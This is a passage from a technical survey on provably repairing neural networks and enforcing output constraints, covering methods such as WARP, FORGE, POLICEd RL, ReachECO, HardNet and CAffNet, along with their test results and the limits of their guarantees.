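The 10,000 images are versions of only 100 photographs, five for each of 20 labels, so they are less varied than 10,000 separate photographs would be. Fine-tuning all layers was also a weak baseline. It left ViT-L/32 with 0.2% accuracy on ordinary images, about what a network would score if it gave nearly every image one of the four repaired labels. More careful settings might have avoided this.

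The computation needed to solve PRoViT's LP depends heavily on the number of labels. In a test with 2,000 images and 400 labels, repairing ViT-L/32 took 42 hours, even on a more powerful machine. Drawdown was still only 0.12 points, compared with 5.7 points for fine-tuning the last layer alone, which took 53 seconds.

The low drawdown seems to be specific to vision transformers. Nawas and colleagues used the LP on the same kind of repair set for the convolutional network ResNet152, and measured a drawdown of 11.3 points for 2,000 images and 20.5 points for 10,000. They did not establish why.

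### WARP: a quadratic program for an inner layer

A classifier with only two labels has a much smaller last layer. In BERT, a language network with about 110 million parameters, and its smaller relative DistilBERT, that layer has 2 × 768 weights. *WARP* instead repairs the layer before it, which has 768 × 768 weights. An activation σ follows the repaired layer (ReLU in DistilBERT, tanh in BERT), so the output is no longer linear in the unknown weights.

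WARP uses two sets of samples: misclassified texts to repair and correctly classified texts to protect. It proceeds as follows:

1. Run every sample through the unchanged earlier layers to obtain the vector v that enters the chosen layer. The class scores are W_c·σ(Wv + b) + b_c, and only W may change.
2. Compute each sample's gap, the score of the desired class minus the highest other score. A positive gap means that the network gives the desired answer.
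3. Replace σ with its tangent at the current pre-activations. If J is the diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ, and w_y and w_c are the rows of W_c for the desired class and its strongest rival, a change ΔW raises the gap by approximately (w_y − w_c)ᵀJΔWv. This is linear in ΔW.
4. Restrict the change to ΔW = UB. The two columns of U are the leading left singular vectors of W, the output directions in which W acts most strongly. They are known, so only the 2 × 768 matrix B is unknown.
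5. Solve a convex QP that keeps B small, requires an approximate gap of at least 1 for each repair sample and at least 0.3 for each protected sample, and permits shortfalls on the repair samples at a high penalty.
6. Update W, compute the true gaps, and repeat with new tangents and a new U until every repair sample has a true gap of at least 1.

The repetition is necessary because a tangent is accurate only near the point where it touches the curve. Suppose the gap is 3·tanh(w) − 1 and w starts at 0. The tangent there reaches 1 at w = 2/3, where the true gap is 0.75. A second step, using the tangent at w = 2/3, raises the true gap to 0.98.

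The QP has one unknown for each entry of B, so their number is rank times input width, or 2 × 768 = 1,536. The paper gives 3,072, but that is the size of an adapter that trains both U and B. Each repair sample adds an unknown for its possible shortfall. Each sample also has one gap constraint, so a repair with 108 faulty and 800 protected samples has 908 gap constraints.

The count of 1,536 equals the number of weights in the two-label last layer, so the low-rank restriction removes much of the freedom that motivated choosing an inner layer. This does not seem to have hurt the results. In one DistilBERT repair, raising the rank from 2 to 32 increased the time from 33 to 989 seconds but barely changed accuracy on new attacks.

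The tests covered two tasks, judging whether a text is positive or negative and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The faulty samples were texts altered to mislead classifiers. Before the first QP, up to 30 steps of ordinary training on eight extra samples gave the chosen layer more influence over the scores.

| Network and task | Samples repaired / protected | Time | Other inputs still correct | Accuracy on new attacks, before and after |
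|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 108 / 800 | 33 s | 91.4% | 22.3%, 69.0% |
| BERT, sentiment | 105 / 800 | 77 s | 92.7% | 23.2%, 64.7% |
| DistilBERT, inference | 47 / 200 | 9 s | 83.8% | 37.4%, 44.1% |
| BERT, inference | 50 / 200 | 15 s | 86.2% | 39.3%, 47.9% |

All the repaired and protected samples ended with the right label. The network had classified all the "other inputs" correctly just before the QP, so the repairs made it misclassify between 7% and 16% of them. On the inference task, accuracy on new attacks remained below the 50% expected from guessing.

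Without any protected samples, the repaired DistilBERT classified only 0.8% of the other sentiment inputs correctly. Since there are two labels, it reversed almost every answer. Accuracy on these inputs rose to 52.9% with 50 protected samples and 95.8% with 2,400, but with 2,400, accuracy on new attacks fell to 64.3%.

### What WARP's certificates cover

The procedure checks the true gaps of the repair samples before it finishes, so their guarantee does not rely on the tangent approximation. If it reaches its limit of 300 rounds before it passes this check, there is no guarantee. The constraints on the protected samples do use the approximation. In the two sentiment repairs, 2 and 14 of the 800 protected samples ended slightly below the required gap of 0.3, though all kept the right label. Checking the finished network on the protected samples shows whether each one meets the required gap.

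*WARP* also gives each repaired sample a radius within which its label cannot change. Let L be the product of the largest factors by which W and W_c can stretch a vector. The activations used here never enlarge a difference, so moving v by a distance r changes the vector of scores by at most Lr, and the difference between two scores by at most √2·Lr. The certified radius is the gap divided by 2L, which keeps this change smaller than the gap.

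The median radius was between 0.21 and 0.31 for DistilBERT and between 0.016 and 0.028 for BERT. In a test with random changes to v, labels typically first flipped at 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT and at 250 to 400 times for BERT. The paper concludes that the samples are much more robust than the certificates show, but random changes are a poor way to find the nearest flip. In 768 dimensions, a thousand random changes would first cross a flat boundary at eight or nine times its true distance, so the nearest flip for DistilBERT could be only about three times the certified radius away.

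The radius applies to v, the vector that enters the repaired layer. WARP does not bound how much v changes when a single word is replaced, so the certificate does not cover a region of input text. The attacks also did not resemble small changes to v. In the DistilBERT sentiment test, only five of 1,207 new attack texts came within 20 certified radii of a repaired sample.

### A region guarantee for BERT

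Tao and Thakur obtained a guarantee over regions of a transformer's input with PREPARED, which uses bounds on the network's values instead of sign patterns. Such bounds also work for smooth activations. For tanh, PREPARED's upper bound is a horizontal line on the left and a tangent to the curve on the right. If the tangent touches the curve at x = 1, the upper bound at x = 0 is 0.34, although tanh is zero there.

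Tao and Thakur used a 12-layer BERT sentiment classifier. The network had to label each sentence correctly even when every number in the sentence's input representation changed by up to ε. DeepT, a verifier for transformers, calculated limits on the values that could reach the editable layers for any of these inputs. PREPARED's LP then adjusted the editable layers so that every combination of values within those limits gave the right label. Attention was in the frozen part of the network, so the LP did not have to model it with unknown weights. Tao and Thakur allowed changes to up to three layers, but their final results came from changing only the last one.

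| | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the test | 66 | 26 |
| Guaranteed before the edit | 60 | 24 or 25 (the paper gives both) |
| Guaranteed after the edit | 66 | 26 |
| Time | 981 s | 326 s |
| Accuracy, originally 84.1% | 83.5% | 82.4% |

The guarantee holds throughout full-dimensional regions, which neither PRoViT nor WARP can achieve. But most of the sentences were already provably robust, so the edit added six guarantees in one test and one or two in the other. The test sets contained only sentences that DeepT could handle. The regions are also so small that they almost certainly contain no other sentence, so the guarantee covers slight numerical changes to a sentence's representation but not rewordings of the sentence.

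### Guaranteed edits to larger language models

In *FORGE* (October 2026), Hsu, Chen and colleagues extended their WARP approach to models that generate text. They edited five models, from GPT-2 to versions of Llama and Qwen with about 3 billion parameters. They changed the output head, the matrix that turns the model's last hidden vector h into a score for each token (a word or part of a word). No activation follows this matrix, so for a fixed h the difference between two scores is exactly linear in the weights.

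FORGE finds where a toxicity classifier's score for the generated text first exceeds 0.1, and identifies the token most responsible. It tries the 30 highest-scoring tokens in that position and sorts them into toxic and acceptable ones. A quadratic program (QP) then adjusts the weights so that the best acceptable token scores at least 0.1 higher than the leading toxic ones. Further constraints preserve earlier repairs and the model's choices on 50 neutral prompts. With a rank of 4, the QP has 3,072 unknowns for GPT-2. FORGE regenerates the text with the new weights and rejects the change if toxicity rises by more than 0.02.

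The QP guarantees the order of the listed tokens after one particular prefix. It does not compare the acceptable token with the whole vocabulary, so an unlisted token could in principle still score highest. The proof also requires h to stay fixed. Many small language models use the edited matrix to represent their input as well, so they would have to keep an unchanged copy for that purpose.

On 1,886 other prompts, the repairs reduced average toxicity by 71 to 90% and a measure of gender bias by 70 to 88%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6 to 20%. Hsu and colleagues also tested a version of FORGE that edits inner layers and gives no guaranteed score gaps. That version raised perplexity less on all five models and reduced bias more on three of them.

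*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) reverses the usual roles of inputs and weights by testing a whole family of weight changes on sampled text. The family consists of 21,874 sign choices in the output head of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Interval calculations check every combination of these choices without listing them. For 11 of 8,192 sampled text openings, at least one combination changed a required prediction. This gives an upper limit of 0.371% on the failure rate in the population the openings came from, with about 99.17% confidence. The limit is statistical, so it does not rule out a failure on any particular new text.

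*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves claims about an edited network over whole regions, including how far a region can grow before the claim fails, but its regions are boxes of numbers between 0 and 1, not sets of texts. Editing methods designed for scale usually measure side effects instead of bounding them. For example, *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) limits the estimated damage to a language model's other abilities during an edit and reports an average loss below 1% on benchmarks. None of these 2026 methods guarantees a large language model's behaviour throughout a region of its input, so the 12-layer BERT network appears to be the largest language model edited with such a guarantee.

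## 2024 to 2026: control systems, added output layers and the limits of the guarantee

The rules in the earlier sections concern a network's output at a single moment. When a network controls a machine, its output changes the machine's state, and the new state becomes the next input. Safety rules for robots and vehicles usually concern these later states, so a guarantee has to cover both the network's output and the machine's response to it. Some methods build this guarantee into the network's parameters, while others add a layer after the network that corrects its output.

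### A buffer beside the unsafe set

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or policy, by rewarding good outcomes and penalizing bad ones. *POLICEd RL* adds a guarantee that a robot will stay within a limit of the form C·s ≤ d, where s is the robot's state. The method defines a buffer next to the limit, made up of all states where C·s is between d − r and d. A robot that starts on the safe side must cross this buffer to break the limit, so it cannot break the limit if C·s never increases inside the buffer.

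The policy is a ReLU network, and POLICE's bias shifts make it affine in the buffer. The robot's response to an action may still be nonlinear. The method therefore assumes that some affine formula predicts the rate of change of C·s to within an error ε, for every state in the buffer and every allowed action. Training must then bring the true rate down to −2ε or less at each vertex of the buffer. The proof has three steps:

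1. At each vertex the true rate is at most −2ε, so the formula gives at most −ε there.
2. The formula and the policy are both affine, so their combination is affine too. By the vertex lemma, the formula gives at most −ε throughout the buffer.
3. The true rate differs from the formula by at most ε, so it is at most zero throughout the buffer.

For example, if ε is 0.1 metres per second, the policy must move the robot away from the limit at 0.2 metres per second or faster at the vertices. Between the vertices, the robot may move away from the limit more slowly, but it never moves towards it.

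The user needs only the value of ε, not the formula or the robot's equations, so the method works with a simulator that the user can run but not inspect. It assumes that the robot responds the same way every time and that an action directly affects how fast C·s changes. A position limit meets the second condition if the actions set the robot's velocity, but not if they set its acceleration. Because a computer chooses actions at intervals, the buffer must be wide enough that the robot cannot jump over it in one step. A point that moves at up to 1 unit per second, with a new action every 0.1 seconds, needs a buffer 0.1 units wide.

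In practice, the user estimates ε and the buffer width from sampled movements. An estimate of ε that is too low voids the guarantee, and one that is too high makes the condition harder to meet. A linear program can determine whether any affine policy satisfies the condition under a given affine formula, but training may fail to find such a policy even when one exists.

In the main test, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to reach a target without entering a forbidden zone. The table covers 500 episodes per method. TD3 is a standard training algorithm, CPO trains with a limit on expected violations, and PPO-Barrier learns a safety certificate alongside the policy.

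| Method | Reached the target with no violation | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | 93.4% | 100% |
| POLICEd RL, trained without a violation penalty | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| PPO-Barrier | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| TD3 | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| CPO | 2.0% | 89.9% |

The second row confirms that being affine does not by itself make a policy safe, since an affine policy can still push the arm towards the forbidden zone. The perfect score in the first row is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.6%, at 95% confidence, and any stronger claim depends on the estimate of ε.

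### Limits that actions affect only with a delay

A pole that is already falling towards its limit cannot stop instantly, because the motor changes only its acceleration. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, handle such cases by including velocity in the buffer. Let y be the limited quantity and y_max its limit. The buffer begins at y_min and contains only states whose velocity towards the limit is at most

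β·(y_max − y),

where β is the highest permitted entry velocity divided by the buffer's width. The permitted velocity therefore falls to zero at the limit.

The policy is again affine in the buffer, and ε is now the error of an affine formula for the acceleration. At each vertex, the acceleration must be at most −2ε − β·(velocity). By the same three steps, it is at most −β·(velocity) throughout the buffer, so the sum of the velocity and βy cannot increase. This sum starts below β·y_max and therefore stays below it, which keeps the velocity within the limit above. The system can approach y_max but cannot cross it while it remains in the buffer.

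In the pendulum test, a cart had to keep a pole within 0.2 radians of vertical. The buffer started at 0.1 radians and covered poles entering at up to 1 radian per second, which gives β = 10. With an estimated ε of 0.53, the acceleration had to be −11.06 radians per second squared or lower at the vertices with the highest velocity, and −1.06 or lower at those with zero velocity. None of the simulated poles that entered the buffer under the constrained policy crossed the 0.2-radian limit, while some did under an ordinary policy trained with the same penalties. The guarantee does not cover poles that enter faster than 1 radian per second, and it lasts only while the cart stays within the buffer's ranges of position and speed.

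The sloping velocity limit also reduces the number of vertices. Angle and velocity form a triangle instead of a rectangle, so the pendulum's four-dimensional buffer has 12 vertices instead of 16. If the action first appears in the third derivative of y, the smallest buffer has 5 combinations of y and its derivatives, compared with 8 for a box. If the action first appears in the fourth derivative, the smallest buffer has 8, compared with 16 for a box. Bouvier and colleagues prove that the counts for the smallest buffer follow the Fibonacci sequence.

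Their second test simulated a space shuttle landing from a height of 500 feet, where the policy controlled the angle between the shuttle's nose and its direction of flight. The buffer covered the last 50 feet, and the maximum descent rate allowed there, in feet per second, was twice the height in feet. Under the affine policy, the simulated shuttles slowed to a rate suitable for landing, while those under the ordinary policy hit the ground at more than 6 feet per second. The guarantee does not cover the slowing needed before the buffer. From the steepest and fastest starting state, the policy had to learn in training to cut the descent rate from 200 to 100 feet per second before the shuttle reached the buffer.

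Both methods enforce one limit at a time. Bouvier and colleagues point out that several limits would require several affine regions, which mPOLICE has since made possible.

### Repairing a controller when the proof fails

By the time a controller reaches a dangerous state, it may be too late to act. If a car is travelling too fast towards an obstacle, its controller should have acted differently several seconds earlier. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that finds the earlier action and changes it.

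ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into a grid of cells and use one fixed action in each. For each time step in turn, it calculates boxes that contain every state the system could reach. If a box leads to a violation, ReachECO searches for other actions that would keep the system safe. If there are none, it goes back one step and searches further ahead. It collects the requirements from all these searches, and a solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies them all. The repair stores the changed actions in a small lookup circuit and leaves the other cells unchanged.

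In the main test, a car had to avoid hitting a slower car ahead. The table gives mean times over five controllers, except for REASSURE, which Kresse and colleagues tested on only one. Some methods received a list of the states in which a collision was already unavoidable.

| Method | Type of controller | Given the unavoidable-collision states | Time | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | grid | yes | 2 s | yes |
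| ReachECO, with full braking as the only new action | grid | no | 19 s | yes |
| Verification and fine-tuning | grid | yes | 25 s | yes |
| Verification and fine-tuning | ReLU | yes | 1,760 s | yes |
| REASSURE | ReLU | yes | 88 s | no |
| Fine-tuning in simulation | ReLU | no | 47 s | no |

REASSURE changed the controller's behaviour least, but the verifier could not process a network with its patches. Every controller fine-tuned in simulation still had some collisions. ReachECO's proofs hold for unlimited time because the set of reachable states stopped growing.

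Whether ReachECO finishes depends on how far ahead it has to search. With 11 candidate actions and no list of unavoidable collisions, the search became infeasible for the largest set of starting states, which required looking at least 11 steps ahead. Restricting the search to full braking made it manageable. ReachECO can also return "unknown", which does not prove that no safe controller exists, because the boxes contain some states that the system never reaches.

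In another test, a controller for a two-dimensional car caused no accident in 1,000 simulated runs but failed verification. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs almost never visited several of these cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original controller had a rare fault there or the boxes were merely too large. All their test systems have few dimensions.

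### Repairing a safety certificate for a new obstacle

A barrier certificate proves that a system never enters an unsafe set. It is a function B of the state that is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe one. For some λ between 0 and 1, the value of B after each step must also be at most λ times its value before the step. B therefore stays at or below zero from any starting state, so the system never reaches an unsafe one. A new obstacle can invalidate the certificate even if the controller doesn't change.

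*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) repairs the certificate only in a box around the obstacle. The certificate is itself a network, B(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the output of its last hidden layer. With φ and the controller fixed, all three conditions are linear in w, so an LP can search for new last-layer weights. If the LP finds none, the method also adjusts the controller, and if that fails too, it retrains both the certificate and the controller inside the box. Finally, it checks that the old and new certificates fit together where the system enters and leaves the box.

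The certificate is not affine in the box, so checking the vertices is not enough. Lv and colleagues instead use a grid of points and a margin. Suppose the value of a condition changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state is within η of a grid point. If the value is at most −Lη at every grid point, it is at most zero everywhere. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

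| Test system | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, third obstacle | Retraining from scratch, first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 14 s | 1,516 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 11 s | 1,310 s |
| Mountain car | 322 s | 29 s | 1,114 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | 86 s | failed within 2 hours |

The LP failed for the first obstacle on all four systems, and on the last two the method had to retrain inside the box. The LP succeeded for most later obstacles because it could start from an already repaired certificate. On the mountain car and the pendulum, repair failed with a box 0.6 times the normal size, while a box 1.4 times the normal size required retraining for about 400 and 860 seconds respectively. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals.

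Instead of repairing the network, a shield can check each action during operation and replace unsafe ones. In 200 runs on B1 with one obstacle, shielding took 270 seconds, about 1.35 seconds per run. The repair took 68 seconds and was done once, so it saved time after about 50 runs. On B2 with three obstacles, repair would have saved time only after about 146 runs. Repair therefore suits obstacles that stay in place. Until the repair finishes, the system has no valid proof for the new obstacle and needs another safeguard, such as stopping.

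### HardNet: correcting the output with a formula

All the methods above prove something about particular parameters. A layer after the network can instead correct each output as the network produces it, whatever the parameters are. If the rule is a(x)·y ≤ b(x) for an output y, the smallest correction is

y − a·ReLU(a·y − b)/‖a‖².

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives an example in which the first output must be at least x times the second. At x = 1, a network output of (3, 5) breaks this rule, and the formula changes it to (4, 4). The formula leaves an output that already obeys the rule unchanged.

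HardNet extends this to several rules at once. Let the rows of a matrix A(x) hold the rules, and let l(x) and u(x) hold the lower and upper limits on A(x)y. The corrected output is

y + A⁺·[ReLU(l − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Multiplying the corrected output by A shows why this works. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, the result is Ay + ReLU(l − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − u), which raises any value below its lower limit to that limit and lowers any value above its upper limit to that limit. Such an inverse exists only if the rows of A are linearly independent, so A can't have more rows than the network has outputs. It must also be possible to satisfy all the rules together.

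In ACAS Xu, the rule that "strong right" has the lowest score gives four independent rows for five outputs, so HardNet could enforce it. These rows are the same for every input, so HardNet needs to calculate A⁺ only once. The layer then adds about 40 multiplications per input to the network's about 13,000. HardNet cannot enforce the "clear of conflict" rule because it contains an "or".

The formula has a simple derivative almost everywhere, so gradients can pass through it during training and the network can adapt to the correction. Min and Azizan prove that if networks of the original type can approximate any continuous function, then with the layer they can approximate any continuous function that obeys the rules, whereas a network made affine in a region can represent only affine functions there.

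### CAffNet: more rules than outputs

HardNet can break a constraint when the rows of A are not independent. For example, a network has one output y and must satisfy y ≤ 1 and 2y ≤ 1. The first rule is redundant, but including it gives A two dependent rows. If the network outputs 2 and HardNet uses the pseudoinverse in place of the missing inverse, it corrects the output by −1.4 to 0.6, which breaks the second rule.

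Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, remove the condition on the rows by trying different combinations of rules:

1. If the network's output obeys every rule, leave it unchanged.
2. Otherwise, take each combination of rules, up to as many as there are outputs, and move the output to a point where those rules hold with equality.
3. Discard the points that break any other rule.
4. Use the remaining point closest to the original output.

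In the example, the first rule gives y = 1, which breaks the second rule. The second gives y = 0.5, which satisfies both, so the layer outputs 0.5. If the rules can be satisfied, at least one combination gives a valid point. A second network can shift the points along the boundary, so the layer does not always have to make the smallest correction.

The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rules. One test had five outputs, five inequalities and three equations. Counting each equation as two inequalities gives 11 rules and 1,023 combinations. A reduced version, CAffNet-Lite, tries only single rules and the largest combinations, which leaves 473. The table gives the results for 1,000 inputs in this test, including those for IPOPT, a conventional optimisation solver.

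| Method | Largest violation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | 0 | 25.7 s |
| Network trained with penalties | 0.0273 | 0.0012 s |
| HardNet | 0.0143 | 0.0018 s |
| CAffNet | 0 | 1.30 s |
| CAffNet-Lite | 0 | 0.71 s |

CAffNet was 20 times as fast as the solver but took more than 700 times as long as HardNet, which was deliberately tested under conditions its guarantee doesn't cover. When the rows are independent, HardNet gives the same kind of guarantee in a small fraction of the time.

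In a second test, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. CAffNet violated none of the constraints, while HardNet and the penalized network each violated 2.6% of them. However, CAffNet averaged about twice as high as the other two on a combined measure of distance from the goal and control effort, where lower is better. When Zhao and colleagues added the layer only after training, the robot became stuck near an obstacle. They also warn that the commands can change abruptly when two valid points are equally close.

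### When each approach suits

Changing the parameters takes time only once, and the finished network runs as fast as before. This works well when the region and rule are fixed and the network runs on hardware with little computing time to spare, such as an aircraft's collision-avoidance unit. The enforcement may take hours, but the user can run it on a larger machine.

An output layer adds computing time to every inference. This time depends on the number of rules and outputs, so a deeper network does not make the layer slower. Output layers suit rules that change with the input, because the layer can receive new limits each time. *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (Bagci, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction of this kind to limit a robot's contact force and velocity. The permitted actions depend on the current state of the robot's low-level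 controller, so the correction recalculates them at every step.

An added output layer also works with any kind of network. Zhao and colleagues attached CAffNet to a transformer in two tests and measured no violations in either. The layer's guarantee covers every input for which the rules can be satisfied, whereas the best result for a repaired transformer covers only tiny input regions. However, the rules must be affine limits on numerical outputs, which excludes most rules about generated text.

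The user of an added output layer must know the robot's equations to turn "do not hit the obstacle" into limits on the controller's action, whereas *POLICEd RL* requires only samples and a safe estimate of ε.

If a rule applies only in one region, an added output layer must also test whether the input lies in that region, and the output can jump at the boundary. Loosening the limits gradually around the region avoids the jump but changes some outputs that needed no correction. Adjusting the parameters of a ReLU network instead always keeps its output continuous.

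### What the guarantee leaves out

A region guarantee does not cover inputs outside the region, so for a controller it matters how the system enters the region. The shuttle policy is provably safe only if the shuttle enters the buffer slowly enough, and ReachECO's proofs apply only when the system starts in one of the listed states.

The constraints themselves may be wrong or incomplete. Zhao and colleagues state that their guarantee does not show that the constraints are complete or that the model of the system is accurate, and they recommend independent validation and monitoring. The parameter-based methods have the same limitation. If an engineer leaves a type of obstacle out of the constraints, the proof is still correct, but it does not rule out a collision with that obstacle.

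Sensor error is easier to handle if the engineer knows its size. In the head-on encounter, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away. If the distance measurement can be wrong by 50 feet, the network may receive any value from 1,450 to 1,850. Enforcing the rule on this wider range covers every possible measurement. Enlarging the box doesn't add vertices, so the computation takes no longer, but the rule then constrains the network in more situations.

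A policy in a buffer needs a further adjustment, because a wrong measurement leads to a different action. Let κ be the largest change this can cause in the rate of C·s. The proof of *POLICEd RL* still works if the rate is at most −2ε − κ at the vertices and the policy is also affine in a strip around the buffer as wide as the measurement error. Because κ depends on the slope of the trained policy, the user has to calculate it after training.

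Often no sensor measures the full state, so software has to estimate it. In *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, Bae, Roh and Choi (2025) note that most certificates for controllers assume access to the true state. They use HardNet's formula to train an estimator whose error has a proven bound. The effect of a wrong initial estimate fades, and the remaining error is at most a constant times the size of the disturbances. The bound assumes that the learned model of the system is accurate enough, so it too depends on data.

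### How a margin absorbs rounding error

The vertex lemma assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. If a neuron's exact pre-activation is at least δ at every vertex, then by the lemma it is at least δ throughout the region. If rounding changes this value by at most e, the computed value is at least δ − e, so its sign is correct whenever e is smaller than δ.

A standard bound gives the size of e. For a neuron with n inputs, the rounding error is at most about

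(n + 1)·u·(|w₁x₁| + … + |w_nx_n| + |b|),

where u is the largest relative error of one operation, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 5 × 10⁻⁴ in half precision. With 64 inputs and a sum of 10 in the brackets, e is about 0.00004 in single precision, so a margin of 0.001 is ample. In half precision e is about 0.3, and the same margin is useless.

Deeper layers also receive the errors of earlier ones. A ReLU never enlarges an error, but the weights can. If the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 8, the error bound in single precision grows from 0.00004 in the first layer to about 0.00035 in the second and 0.003 in the third. A margin of 0.001 is therefore not provably enough for the third layer, although the actual errors are probably much smaller. A user could choose a larger δ for deeper layers or compute those layers in higher precision.

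The output rule needs its own allowance for rounding error, like the one for the training tolerance ε. If the computed output can exceed the exact one by up to E, the limit during enforcement should be d − E. HardNet and CAffNet also need this allowance because they move a violating output exactly onto the limit, where a rounding error can push it across. The deployed output can satisfy an equality constraint only approximately.

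The effect of rounding the stored weights, for example to eight bits, is simpler to check. The rounded network is still a ReLU network, so the user can pass the vertices through it in high precision and see whether the signs and the rule still hold. Verifying what a network computes in finite-width arithmetic is harder in general. Wurm cites a proof that this problem is PSPACE-complete for specifications about bit patterns, so it is at least as hard as ordinary verification and probably harder.

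The theorems behind *POLICEd RL*, its follow-up and CAffNet assume exact arithmetic, so they do not cover rounding error. The zero violations these papers report come from tests, and CAffNet's are zero to four decimal places. Lv and colleagues' margins cover the distance between grid points, and a user would have to enlarge them to cover rounding too. ReachECO largely avoids rounding error in the controller, because the controller is a digital circuit with whole-number outputs and the repair changes it exactly as the proof assumes.

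### Changes after the proof

Hardware can alter the parameters while the network is in use. Radiation or an attack can flip a bit in memory, and analog chips store every weight with a small error. A margin can tolerate small errors for a given region. If each weight and the bias of a first-layer neuron can drift by τ, its pre-activation at a vertex v changes by at most τ·(|v₁| + … + |v_n| + 1). A flipped bit can change a weight by far more than any practical margin can absorb. Wurm notes that engineers protect memory with redundancy and error-correcting codes rather than verification.

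Deliberately changing a network's parameters can invalidate earlier proofs about it, because even a small change to the parameters can change its behaviour substantially. APRNN's ACAS Xu repair, for instance, introduced violations at some points where the original network had been safe. After changing weights or biases, engineers therefore have to verify every other safety property again, including those that held before the repair.

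Local patches reduce this work. ReachECO changes the action only in the repaired cells, so any property that concerns only the actions in other cells still holds. Engineers need to recheck properties of the system's movement, because a changed action can lead the system into states it never reached before. With an output layer, they can retrain the whole network without losing the guarantee, as long as the layer and its rules stay the same. They still have to test how well the new network performs, since the layer ensures only that the outputs are permitted.
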